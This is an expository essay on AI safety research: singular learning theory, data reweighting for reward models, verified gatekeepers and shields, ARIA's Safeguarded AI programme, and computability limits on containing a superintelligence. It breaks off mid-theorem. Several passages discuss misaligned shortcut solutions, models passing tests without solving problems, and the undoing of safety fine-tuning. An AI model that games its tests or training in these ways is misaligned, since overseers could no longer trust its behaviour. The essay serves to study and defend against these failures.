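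A commenter called the theory impressive but said its failure to connect with the most advanced models suggests the answer lies in the data. The reviewer was unconvinced, because what a system learns from data also depends on the system. A rock, for example, learns nothing from any amount of data. But the reviewer also recalled a 2016 result that shows why a theory can't leave out the data. Neural networks can easily fit random labels, making almost no errors on the training examples but doing no better than guessing on new ones. Any bound that depends only on the training error, the number of examples and the network's size has the same value for random labels as for real ones, so it can't guarantee better performance than guessing.

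### How data shapes structure

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that data is central to alignment, the problem of making an AI system try to do what people want. The paper notes that most alignment methods work by changing what a model trains on. Developers fine-tune it on chosen examples or reward the answers that people prefer. The data shapes the network's internal structure, which determines how the network behaves in new situations. Two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers in different ways, so they may behave differently on other inputs. Tests that resemble the training data will not reveal the difference.

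Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues therefore want a science of how data produces structure. They expect some readers to object that trial and error has worked well enough. They reply, as Hoogland (2025) does in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, that steam engines came to need thermodynamics once pressures rose. Others object that the necessary understanding is out of reach. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues admit this is quite plausible, but note that astronomers once thought the same about the inside of stars.

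### The free energy of a solution

Their most precise example comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed for over two decades. It mainly concerns Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner does not settle on one set of weights, but gives every possible set a probability that depends on how well it predicts n training examples. To compare two solutions, theorists add up the probability in a small region around each. The negative logarithm of that total, apart from a constant that all regions share, is the region's free energy. For large n it is approximately

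F = nL + λ log n

Here L is the solution's average loss, log is the natural logarithm, and λ is the local learning coefficient, which measures the solution's complexity. Learning favors the solution with the lower free energy.

The coefficient λ describes how quickly the region of nearly equally good weights shrinks as the permitted excess loss ε falls. Halving ε reduces the region's volume by a factor of 2^λ. If the excess loss is w₁² + w₂², the permitted weights form a disc of area πε, which halves along with ε, so λ = 1. If the excess loss is w₁² and w₂ has no effect, the permitted weights form a strip whose width falls only by a factor of √2, so λ = 1/2. Solutions whose weights can vary more without raising the loss much have a lower λ and count as simpler under the theory.

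Suppose solution A has λ = 10, and solution B has λ = 50 but a loss that is 0.01 lower. Then

F_A − F_B = 0.01n − 40 log n

The learner prefers A while this is negative, which is the case until n reaches about 42,600.

| Examples, n | A's penalty for higher loss, 0.01n | B's penalty for complexity, 40 log n | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 368 | A |
| 40,000 | 400 | 424 | A |
| 45,000 | 450 | 429 | B |
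| 100,000 | 1,000 | 461 | B |

The change is abrupt because a free energy difference of d corresponds to odds of eᵈ. The odds shift from more than a billion to one in favour of A at 40,000 examples to more than a billion to one in favour of B at 45,000. The formula omits smaller terms, but even if these added 10 to the difference, the crossing point would move by only about 1,100 examples.

### What the formula implies for safety training

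Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues interpret A as a simple but misaligned solution and B as the complex behaviour that developers intend. Human values involve many rules, exceptions and fine distinctions, so a shortcut that gets most cases right may well be simpler than the intended behaviour. In this example, the training data specifies the right behaviour perfectly, since B has the lower loss, but a learner with 40,000 examples still adopts the shortcut.

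The loss gap depends on how often the training examples distinguish the two solutions. If the shortcut adds 1 to the loss on 1% of the examples, the average gap is 0.01, as above. If such examples make up 10% of the data and neither solution's λ changes, the learner switches to B at about 3,200 examples. If they make up 0.1%, it switches at about 527,000. If no example distinguishes the solutions, the learner stays with A however much data it gets. Developers may therefore gain more by finding cases where a shortcut and the intended behaviour disagree than by collecting more of the usual data.

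The formula also gives a reason to worry about further training. Suppose a learner has seen 50,000 safety examples with an average gap of 0.01. The shortcut's total penalty is 500 and B's penalty for complexity is 433, so the learner prefers B. Now add ordinary examples on which both solutions do equally well. The shortcut's penalty stays at 500 while B's keeps growing, and beyond a total of about 268,000 examples the learner prefers the shortcut again. This again assumes that λ does not change. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite experiments in which people easily undid the effects of safety fine-tuning, but they do not show that this mechanism was the cause.

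Unlike Bayesian learning, real training moves one set of weights in small steps, and it might never return to an earlier solution, even if that solution has a lower free energy. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that most of the theory's results concern the Bayesian case, but they cite one experiment in which real training and Bayesian learning agreed. In it, small transformers learning to solve regression problems first approached a simple, general method and later settled on a more complex solution that relied on memorised cases and had a lower loss. A preference for simplicity can therefore help as well as harm.

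The example above assumes a fixed source of data. Agents that learn from the results of their own actions pose a further problem, because their behaviour affects which data they see.

### Choosing data for a desired structure

If data determines structure, developers could try to work backwards from the structure they want to the data that would produce it. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) do this with a quantity called susceptibility. They measure a property of a trained network, such as how much the weights of one component can vary before the loss rises. A training example's susceptibility is the rate at which that measurement would change if the example counted slightly more in training.

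They can estimate it without retraining. They sample many sets of weights close to the trained ones and check whether the measurement tends to be high when the loss on the example is low. The susceptibilities form a matrix χ, and a small change dh in the weighting of the data changes the measurements by

dμ = χ dh

To get a desired change dμ, they choose the smallest dh that satisfies this equation. Suppose there is one measurement and two kinds of example, with susceptibilities of 3 and 4. The smallest changes that raise the measurement by 5 are then 0.6 for the first kind and 0.8 for the second, since 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. LiSeCo finds its smallest correction in the same way, but it changes activations instead of data. It always hits its target because a probe's reading is exactly a weighted sum of activations. Changing the data can miss the target, because a network's response to its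 training data is linear only for very small changes, and useful changes are larger.

Wang and Murfet first tried the method on a language model with 3 million parameters. They targeted the induction circuit, which lets a model continue a repeated phrase by predicting "cat" after "the cat … the". They trained four models for each of four factors, making the relevant words count zero, one, two or four times as much as usual. With a factor of zero, the circuit hardly formed. Higher factors made it appear sooner and grow stronger.

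Their second experiment is closer to the safety problem. Small transformers learned to judge whether strings of brackets were correctly nested, as in "(())". The training data left out strings like ")(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting, but counting gives the wrong answer on every string that was left out.

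Wang and Murfet trained 100 networks on each of three datasets. With the original data, average accuracy on the missing strings was 31%. When they added strings that are nearly nested, which they expected to make the nesting solution more complex, all 100 networks learned to count, and accuracy fell to 0.4%. When they added strings with nearly equal numbers of brackets, accuracy rose to 49.7%. Both shifts were in the predicted direction, and neither set of added strings distinguished the two solutions. But many networks still learned to count when the added strings were meant to promote nesting.

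The method also worked for a different reason than Wang and Murfet intended. They meant the second set of strings to make the counting solution more complex, but measurements showed that both solutions became simpler, the nesting solution more than the counting one. They suggest that their changes may have been too large for the linear approximation. Developers who rely on this method in a safety argument would need to know when the approximation fails, but there is no bound on its error yet.

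### From brackets to a reward model

Timaeus, a research group that applies singular learning theory to alignment, once said that a core uncertainty was whether such measurements would work on larger models. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) have since applied susceptibilities to Gemma 2 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. They turned it into a reward model, which scores answers so that developers can train other models to give better ones. Reward models learn from pairs of answers, with one in each pair marked as better. They often favour long and elaborately formatted answers because the answers marked as better tend to be longer.

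Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench, a test that includes an Easy part, where the better answer is also the longer or more formatted one, and a Hard part, where the better answer is the plainer one. They looked for weights on 74,508 training pairs that would raise the loss on the Easy part and lower it on the Hard part, then trained new models with those weights. One version had three targets, one for each part of the test. The other had fifteen, with separate targets for subjects such as chat, code and mathematics. The table shows average accuracy over five training runs.

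| Test | Ordinary training | Three targets | Fifteen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| All of RM-Bench | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| RewardBench 2, a separate test | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

The gain of 14.2 percentage points on the Hard part is similar to the best gain from another published method. The weights also worked without recalculation on the versions of Gemma with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and partly on Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests they capture something about the data and not only about one network.

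The averages hide a large drop on the RM-Bench safety questions that a model should answer rather than refuse. On the Easy version of these, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% with three targets. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to a small class of training pairs in which the worse answer was a short refusal, and an experiment on those pairs confirmed the explanation. Being able to find the cause is an advantage of the method, but the theory had not predicted the drop, and they found the cause only after the drop appeared in a test.

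The work is also far from a guarantee in other ways. Wang and colleagues say that the linear approximation is not guaranteed to hold at the strength they used, so they tried various strengths and targets and kept those that worked. They used RM-Bench both to set the targets and to measure success, and they also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the settings. The bracket experiment aimed at a particular algorithm, but the targets here were losses on tests, so we cannot tell from a lower loss on the Hard part how the network now judges answers.

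### Typical behaviour and exceptions

All three researchers work at Resolution, a nonprofit launched in June 2026 by people from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, it now has the money to pursue rigorous alignment research on a scale closer to that of the leading AI companies. For some reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn from rewards, theorists have proved that the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low with enough training and data. Resolution points out that no such proof exists for neural networks and does not plan to look for one. It hopes instead to prove guarantees that assume certain facts about training, and then to make practice match those assumptions as closely as possible. A mismatch between the two is called an assumption failure.

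The bracket task suggests how knowledge of structure could extend a guarantee beyond the training data. A proof that a network checks the nesting exactly would cover every string, including those missing from training. Singular learning theory can help estimate how likely training is to produce such a network, but it does not prove that a given network checks the nesting exactly.

The theories now advancing predict a model's average loss, but a guarantee has to cover each individual case. In physics, predictions about averages can be almost as good as guarantees. A gas's pressure combines the effects of so many molecules that it practically never departs from the predicted value, and nobody chooses which molecules hit the wall. A model's loss on a large test is also an average, which helps explain why theorists can predict it so well. But harm can come from one answer to one prompt, and an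 attacker may have chosen that prompt. If the loss on one text in a million rose by 10, the average would rise by 0.00001, too little for anyone to notice.

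## Checking actions from outside the network

A theory that predicts a network's typical behaviour does not establish what the network will do in a particular case. People can instead use a program outside the network to check each action before it takes effect. The program allows an action only if a proof shows that the action is acceptable, so the network does not need to be small or well understood.

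*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) developed this idea into a general framework called guaranteed safe AI. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the paper's seventeen contributors. The framework has three parts. The specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification, and where it can't be exact, it should allow for too many possibilities rather than too few. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a bound on the probability of harm.

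Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. In some fields, it may likewise be easier to describe how actions change the world than to explain how a network chooses them. They add that only experience will show which fields these are.

### One pump setting, from proposal to action

Suppose a network controls the pump that fills a town's water tank, and the water level has to stay between 1 and 4 metres. Every hour the network reads a gauge and proposes a pump setting u, which is how many metres the pump would raise the level in the next hour if nobody used any water. The pump can deliver any u from 0 to 0.5.

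The world model consists of three statements. The gauge reading r is within 0.05 metres of the true level. The town's use lowers the level by between 0.1 and 0.3 metres an hour. Both flows are steady within each hour, so the level can't cross a limit and return before the next reading. After an hour, the level therefore lies between

r − 0.05 + u − 0.3 and r + 0.05 + u − 0.1

The specification requires the lower figure to be at least 1 and the higher one at most 4, which comes to

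1.35 ≤ r + u ≤ 4.05

Suppose the gauge reads 3.8 and the network proposes 0.4. The sum is 4.2, so the level could reach 4.15, and the verifier rejects the proposal. The network then proposes 0.2. The sum is 4.0, so the level will end the hour between 3.65 and 3.95. Checking this calculation doesn't require knowing why the network proposed 0.2. The verifier records the calculation as a certificate, which the pump's control unit rechecks before starting the pump.

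Checking one hour at a time is enough only if an acceptable setting will still exist an hour later. Here one always will, because setting the pump to 0.4 when the gauge reads 3.6 or less, and to 0 when it reads more, always passes the check. By induction, the level can stay within its limits for as long as the model is right. This argument fails for a slower pump whose setting can change by only 0.1 an hour. At a reading of 3.5, a setting of 0.5 passes the check, but in the next hour the pump can't go below 0.4, and the level could reach 4.25. The verifier would have to check more than one hour ahead.

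The certificate also guarantees nothing if a water main breaks and the level drops by 0.9 metres an hour, even though the arithmetic is still correct. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want operators to keep comparing the world model with what happens, and to have a trustworthy backup controller that takes over when the two disagree. After the setting of 0.2, the gauge should read between 3.6 and 4.0, so a reading of 3.1 shows that the model is wrong. The simple rule could serve as the backup. It would not stop the fall, but it would give engineers about four hours before the level dropped below 1 metre.

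A faulty specification is harder to notice. If the specification limits only the water level, and the pump can draw from two wells, one of them contaminated, the level stays within its limits whichever well the network uses, and the gauge readings remain consistent with the model.

### Levels of rigour

Most tasks are harder to describe than the tank, so Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component on its own scale. The table gives examples from the bottom, middle and top of each scale.

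| Component | Weak | Intermediate | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: a model of causes and effects that experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the property holds in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 2: ordinary language, interpreted by an AI | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts |
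| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proven bound, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The tank has a world model at about level 3, a specification at level 3 and a verifier at level 10. Clipping a number to [0, 1] needs no world model, so it belongs at level 5 on the world-model scale. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the levels by how much safety each would provide if somebody achieved it, even when nobody knows how, as with a level 7 specification.

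Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, which rules out every kind of red teaming. Level 8 requires a known limit on how much the verifier has left unchecked after a finite time, and level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because people only have to understand the short program that checks the proof. One system can also mix levels, with an exact model of its own sensors and a much rougher model of the people around it.

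They also give a formula for what an imperfect world model costs. If the chance that the model is wrong in any one step is at most ε, whatever happened before, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the model of the tank has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong in any given hour. The bound is 99.8% for a day but only 42% for a year. A bound of 99% for a year would require an ε of about one in 870,000, which would take many years of records to support. This is one reason to approve a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or hand over to the backup.

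### Shields

The gate in the tank example blocks an unsafe proposal and waits for a better one. A moving robot can't always wait, so engineers often use a shield, a program that replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. At a reading of 3.8, a shield for the tank would change a setting of 0.4 to 0.25, the highest setting that passes. If the shield checks every action, the guarantee depends only on the shield and the world model, so it would hold even if an attacker had trained the network.

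Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, describe two drawbacks of replacing unsafe actions. Finding a safe replacement can take too long for a robot that has to act many times a second. The replacement may also be a poor choice for the task, even if it is close to the original action. For example, if a robot keeps turning right towards its goal and the shield keeps turning it left to avoid a table, the robot stays safe but makes no progress.

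Engineers can reduce both drawbacks by proving in advance that the network is safe for most inputs and using the shield only for the rest. But verifiers can't handle networks as large as those that now process camera images and follow spoken or written instructions.

### A small verified module on a large model

Corsi and colleagues solve this by splitting the robot's controller in two. A large pretrained model reduces the camera image and the instruction to a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network, with two layers of 32 neurons, receives that list and readings from simple safety sensors, such as the robot's position or its distance from obstacles in 11 directions. The small network chooses the action and is the only part they verify.

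A typical property forbids certain actions for certain sensor readings, such as driving forwards when an obstacle is close ahead. The verifier requires the small network to satisfy the property whatever list of numbers it receives from the large model, so the proof still holds if the large model misinterprets the image or detects an object that isn't there. Corsi and colleagues can also replace the large model without changing the method, and in one version they used SmolVLA, an existing robot-control model.

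Tests of the design used three simulated tasks. In Playground, a disc moves around a flat arena to a coloured target. In the indoor task, a wheeled robot in a room six metres square drives to the place named in an instruction. In the outdoor task, a four-legged robot crosses an area 16 metres square. Verification ran once, before the robot started, and took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes. The table gives averages over three runs, with and without the shield.

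| Task | Success | Safety violations | Actions replaced | Share of inputs certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0.09% | 99.4% |
| Indoor, custom model | 73.1% / 71.3% | 1.3% / 0% | 0.12% | 78.9% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 80.1% / 68.2% | 2.7% / 0% | 1.13% | 91.2% |
| Outdoor | 89.6% / 87.2% | 1.6% / 0% | 0.74% | 82.7% |

The shield removed every violation, and in three cases the success rate hardly fell. With SmolVLA, the success rate fell by 12 percentage points, although the shield replaced only about one action in 90. An indoor run can last 500 steps, so at that rate the shield can replace five or six actions in a run.

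Corsi and colleagues then tested a version of the indoor controller on a real robot, without an overhead view of the room. The robot never collided in 18 runs with the shield, but collided in 27.8% of runs without it. It reached its goal in 61.1% of runs in both cases. Zero collisions in 18 runs is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate of up to about 15%, so most of the case for safety has to come from the verification.

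That verification doesn't give a worst-case guarantee, because the verifier relies partly on sampling. It establishes with 99.99% confidence (97.6% for the real robot) that at most 0.5% of the inputs it certifies as safe are unsafe. Actions on certified inputs bypass the shield, so nothing catches a mistake there. A shield that checked every action would not have this gap. Corsi and colleagues prove that the rate of violations is at most this 0.5% multiplied by the certified share of inputs and by the density of the robot's visits where they are most concentrated. If the robot visited all inputs equally, the density would be 1 and the bound would be below 0.5%. But if the robot spends its time in a thousandth of the possible inputs, the density is at least 1,000 somewhere, and the bound exceeds 100% and rules nothing out.

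The properties also cover only what the safety sensors can measure. In an example from Corsi and colleagues, a robot should not put a glass cup down near the edge of a table. Recognising the cup and the edge depends on the large model, which nobody has verified.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public attempt to build the whole framework is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government research funder. David Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. According to its present director, the programme's aims in early 2024 were to show that the most advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper" (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*). One part of the programme would develop languages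 and software for world models, specifications and proofs. Another, with £18 million, would train AI to use them. A third would apply the result, and its call for proposals listed energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as possible uses (archived on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page). By April 2025, ARIA had funded nine teams to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

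In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the £18 million training project shortly before the application deadline. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so ordinary progress would probably supply the skills the project was meant to develop. ARIA moved the money to the software tools. It later dropped a planned second round of physical-world applications and turned to cybersecurity.

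The stated reasons apply to gatekeepers in general, and neither shows any flaw in the mathematics. ARIA had assumed that developers might not release high-risk AI openly, but concluded that events had proved this wrong. A gatekeeper constrains only the people who use it, so it offers little protection if others can get equally dangerous models without one. Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple, also wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, for instance by hardening the software that attackers would target.

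The programme runs until the end of 2027 and has so far delivered mainly preparatory work. ARIA has funded 22 theory projects, which, according to its *Funded projects*, are meant to produce a single definition of the new languages, about as long as a dissertation. Several of those projects have ended. A team working on the supply of medicines interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of its processes and is now testing tools with companies. In December 2026, according to the latest version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the main set of tools was still being built and tested, and ARIA reported no gatekeeper in use. It had also chosen eight cybersecurity projects, with £22 million between them, on subjects from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android phones.

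### When machines write the proofs

Until recently, the labor of finding proofs would have been reason enough to doubt such plans. Ammann notes in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, an operating system core, took about 27 person-years. At that rate, a program of a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years.

AI has changed this quickly. On a 2025 collection of more than 12,000 programming tasks, ordinary language models wrote code with a valid proof for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, but only 44% and 27% in two others. In October 2026, Claude proved security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries and, in doing so, found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The proofs are 180 million lines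 long, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). They cover the compiled code that computers run, so they don't depend on the compiler, the program that translates what programmers write, being free of errors. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

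No person could read proofs of this length or needs to, but people do have to read the statement that was proved. As Ammann puts it, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Checking the statement is a small burden for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians have agreed on it for more than a century, but software rarely comes with an agreed statement of what it should do.

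A theorem about a program can be correct without ruling out every important failure. Ammann reports that a team working on Lean used AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. This property is valuable, but a program that compresses nothing and leaves every file unchanged also has it. The theorem also covers only files that the compressor produced, not the damaged or forged files an attacker would send to the decompressor. To rule out each such case, somebody has to think of a further theorem and prove it.

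One way to avoid writing a specification is to use an existing program as one. The company Harmonic did this with its AI agent Aristotle, which proved that a faster version of a library for arithmetic with large numbers gives the same results as the original (Fonseca, in *Full-stack verification is the new trend*). Any bug in the original is then in the faster version too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also look for cases in which two proposed specifications disagree. For the tank, "the level stays between 1 and 4 metres" and "the gauge reads between 1 and 4" disagree when the gauge is stuck, and an engineer who sees that case will know at once which one to choose.

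When proofs are easy to produce, two other assumptions matter more. The first is that the proof checker has no errors, because an AI that searches through millions of possible proofs may find one that the checker accepts only because of a bug. Ammann therefore suggests verifying proof checkers themselves. The second is that the proof applies to the program that is running. A company could prove one version safe and install another, so regulators would need evidence that the certificate matches the software on the machine they are inspecting.

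Machine-written proofs may also improve AI itself. A model that learns programming from tests can learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. Dalrymple expects a proof checker to be much harder to fool, because a proof has to cover every case.

### Can anyone model biology or human society?

Faster proof search cannot fix a wrong world model. Engineers can describe a water tank in three sentences, but critics doubt that anyone can describe a human body or an economy closely enough for a proof to mean much. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and understandable, and note that such a model would amount to a human-level AI.

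Biology has the same difficulty. One proposed AI would approve orders for synthetic DNA only if the risk of a harmful use is below a set limit. Its world model would have to connect molecular structure to disease. A gene of 1,000 letters has about 10⁶⁰² possible sequences, and biologists have studied only a tiny fraction of them. Even the model behind the verified vancomycin controller, which treats the body as a single container, leaves out nearly everything a doctor knows about a patient.

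Having AI learn the model from data instead is harder than it looks, as Jie Zou, a safety researcher at the University of York, explains (Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*). Today's learned world models are good at predicting what usually happens next, but a safety argument has to establish what would cause a different outcome if conditions changed or somebody acted differently. Suppose drivers slow down in fog and therefore crash no more often than on clear days. A model trained on their records could predict that fog does not raise the risk of a crash, and a car that relied on it would not slow down. Zou also observes that these models usually leave out the assumptions and operating limits on which a safety claim depends, and proposes building models around explicit causes.

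Proponents reply that a world model may be vague as long as it errs in the safe direction. The model of the tank already covers a whole town's water use without explaining why people open their taps. It includes only the range by which they together lower the level, between 0.1 and 0.3 metres an hour. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for people in general. The model lists everything they might do, and the verifier checks the action against each possibility. For example, a robot could be safe around people if it can stop in time whichever way they step.

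The drawback of a vaguer model is that it permits fewer actions. If the town might use up to 0.6 metres an hour, more than the pump can deliver, no setting is provably safe when the tank is almost at its lower limit. This drawback may make the method unusable for a chatbot. Readers can respond to a message in almost any way, including ways that hurt them, so a model that allows for every response would block every message. To let any message through, the model has to exclude some responses, which requires knowledge of human behaviour that critics say nobody has.

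Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then an accurate model of the world must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because an AI could succeed with a model of only the few things its plan depends on and correct its mistakes along the way, while a safety proof has to cover every way the AI could cause harm. And if the AI's model consists of billions of weights, people can't use it for a proof until somebody translates it into a form they can audit.

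They also reply that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. A regulator can then dispute each assumption, which is impossible when developers report only that a system did well in tests. This is a good argument for writing world models, but it doesn't make any particular model accurate enough for a guarantee.

### Bounded tasks, software and hardware

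Much of the dispute disappears for narrow tasks. The developers of a self-driving car can specify that the whole car must not hit anything, without defining what a pedestrian looks like. They can then prove that the car meets this specification under stated conditions, such as certain roads and weather. Monitors check whether the conditions still hold, and if they don't, a backup with a simpler specification brings the car to a safe stop.

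Software is even better suited, because people design the environment a program runs in. A programming language has exact rules, so the world model for a login program can be nearly complete. Besides secure logins, the early goals of Dalrymple and colleagues include AI chips that work only in permitted places and DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens. Such a synthesiser would only have to compare each order with a list of banned sequences, so it wouldn't need a model of disease, but it would still make a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

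There is evidence that verified software resists real attackers. Between 2012 and 2017, the US defence research agency DARPA built flight-control software with verified parts, including some for a helicopter that carries a crew. Expert teams tried to break into it and failed. In ARIA's cybersecurity projects, a separate team will also attack the results of each eight-week stage of work.

Even so, a proof about a model of a computer may not hold for the physical machine. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. In one kind of attack, a program repeatedly reads the same rows of a memory chip until electrical disturbance changes bits in neighbouring rows. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents does not rule out this attack.

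For AI itself, the most promising specifications may concern what a model can do to the computers around it. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 experts from industry, government and research, who ranked formal verification of security properties ninth among the top priorities for AI security. The aim is to prevent specific dangerous actions, such as a model sending out data without permission. A proof could show that no program on a machine can send the model's weights over the network, but it would not stop an employee from stealing the disk that stores them.

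## What computability and complexity theory rule out

Every gatekeeper needs a checker that can tell acceptable programs or actions from unacceptable ones. Computability theory studies what computers can work out given unlimited time, and it shows that checkers have limits. Some researchers infer from these limits that nobody could contain a superintelligence. Complexity theory studies how much time computing an answer takes. Hard problems can make checking too slow, but encryption and digital signatures depend on them.

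### From the halting problem to harm

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt. Suppose someone had written such a predictor, H. They could then write a program D that reads the code of any program and uses H to predict whether that program halts when it receives its own code as input. D runs forever if H predicts that the program halts, and halts if H predicts that it doesn't. When D receives its own code, it halts exactly when H predicts that it won't, so H is wrong about D.

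Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to any property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. For example, no program can decide for every program whether it ever outputs the number 7. Properties of the code itself, such as its length, remain easy to check.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, apply the halting problem to harm. They grant that people can state exactly what counts as harm, and ask whether a program called Harm could predict, for every program and input, whether running it will harm humans. Their proof that it can't has four steps:

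1. Take any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation, so it can't harm anyone by itself.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and, once T has finished, runs a fixed routine that harms people.
3. If T halts, the routine starts and HaltHarm does harm. If T runs forever, the routine never starts and HaltHarm is harmless.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. A correct answer is "yes" exactly when T halts on I.

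Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Alfonseca and colleagues then move from prediction to containment. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. They assume that a superintelligence can simulate any program and can receive any program as input. It follows that no strategy can contain a superintelligence in this sense.

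### What a cautious checker can still do

The theorem is correct, but it rules out only a procedure that judges every program correctly. Under this definition, a strategy that stops every harmful program and some harmless ones doesn't count as containment, though many safety engineers would accept it. For example, a gate can block any program that lacks a proof of harmlessness. It would block HaltHarm unnecessarily when T runs forever and nobody can prove it, but it would never let a harmful version run.

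Because harmlessness is undecidable, every sound gate of this kind must also refuse some harmless programs. Suppose every harmless program had a proof of harmlessness in some formal system. A checker could then simulate any program while searching for its proof, and would eventually find either the harm or the proof. This would decide harmlessness for all programs, which is impossible.

A gate may be able to prevent harm without predicting what a program will do. It can let HaltHarm run and stop it when it tries to start the harmful routine, just as the gate on the water tank checks each pump setting when the network proposes it. The gate therefore doesn't need to determine whether T halts, but it must recognise the harmful action in time. Whether it can do so depends on the specification and the world model.

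The proof also requires unlimited memory or unlimited inputs. A language model with fixed weights that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. Because that number is finite, a program that tried every input would eventually decide any checkable property of the model's outputs. An agent that saves files has more memory, but an agent with m bits of memory in total has at most 2ᵐ states, and a checker could in principle explore them all.

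No computer could finish either search, and the NP-completeness of verification is a reason to doubt that any shortcut works for every network. A time limit also helps in theory, since a checker can determine whether a program does harm within N steps by simulating those steps. But by the time hierarchy theorem, no checker can do this much faster than the simulation for every program. Real networks are therefore hard to check because of the amount of computation required, not because of undecidability.

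Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They say that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would use a general-purpose programming language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. They think machines would need these features to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

The programming language is not a serious obstacle to verification. A theorem about all programs doesn't show that any particular program lacks a proof. Engineers wrote the seL4 operating system core in C and verified it, although people can also write C programs that nobody knows how to analyse.

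An example from Alfonseca and colleagues supports the view that particular programs can be analysed even when no general method exists. They discuss busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before halting, and report that about 40 five-state machines had still not been analysed successfully. No general method can find the busy beaver of every size, but in 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The six-state record holder in their paper runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps, so nobody could have simulated it, yet mathematicians know that it halts. This also counts against the claim by Alfonseca and colleagues that strict containment requires simulating the program.

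The point about rich inputs is stronger. A gate that requires proofs might block most of the plans that would help against an epidemic, and nobody knows how much less useful this would make the system.

### A theorem about complexity that leaves policies provable

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) looks for a limit on checking individual actions. The theorem uses Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how briefly a program can describe a string. For a string x, K(x) is the number of bits in the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits.

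Hasan encodes an AI system's input, its output and the policy it should follow as one string x, and writes P(x) for the statement that the output complies with the policy. The theorem concerns any formal system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a program can list. For all large enough n, the system contains no proof of

P(x) and K(x) > n

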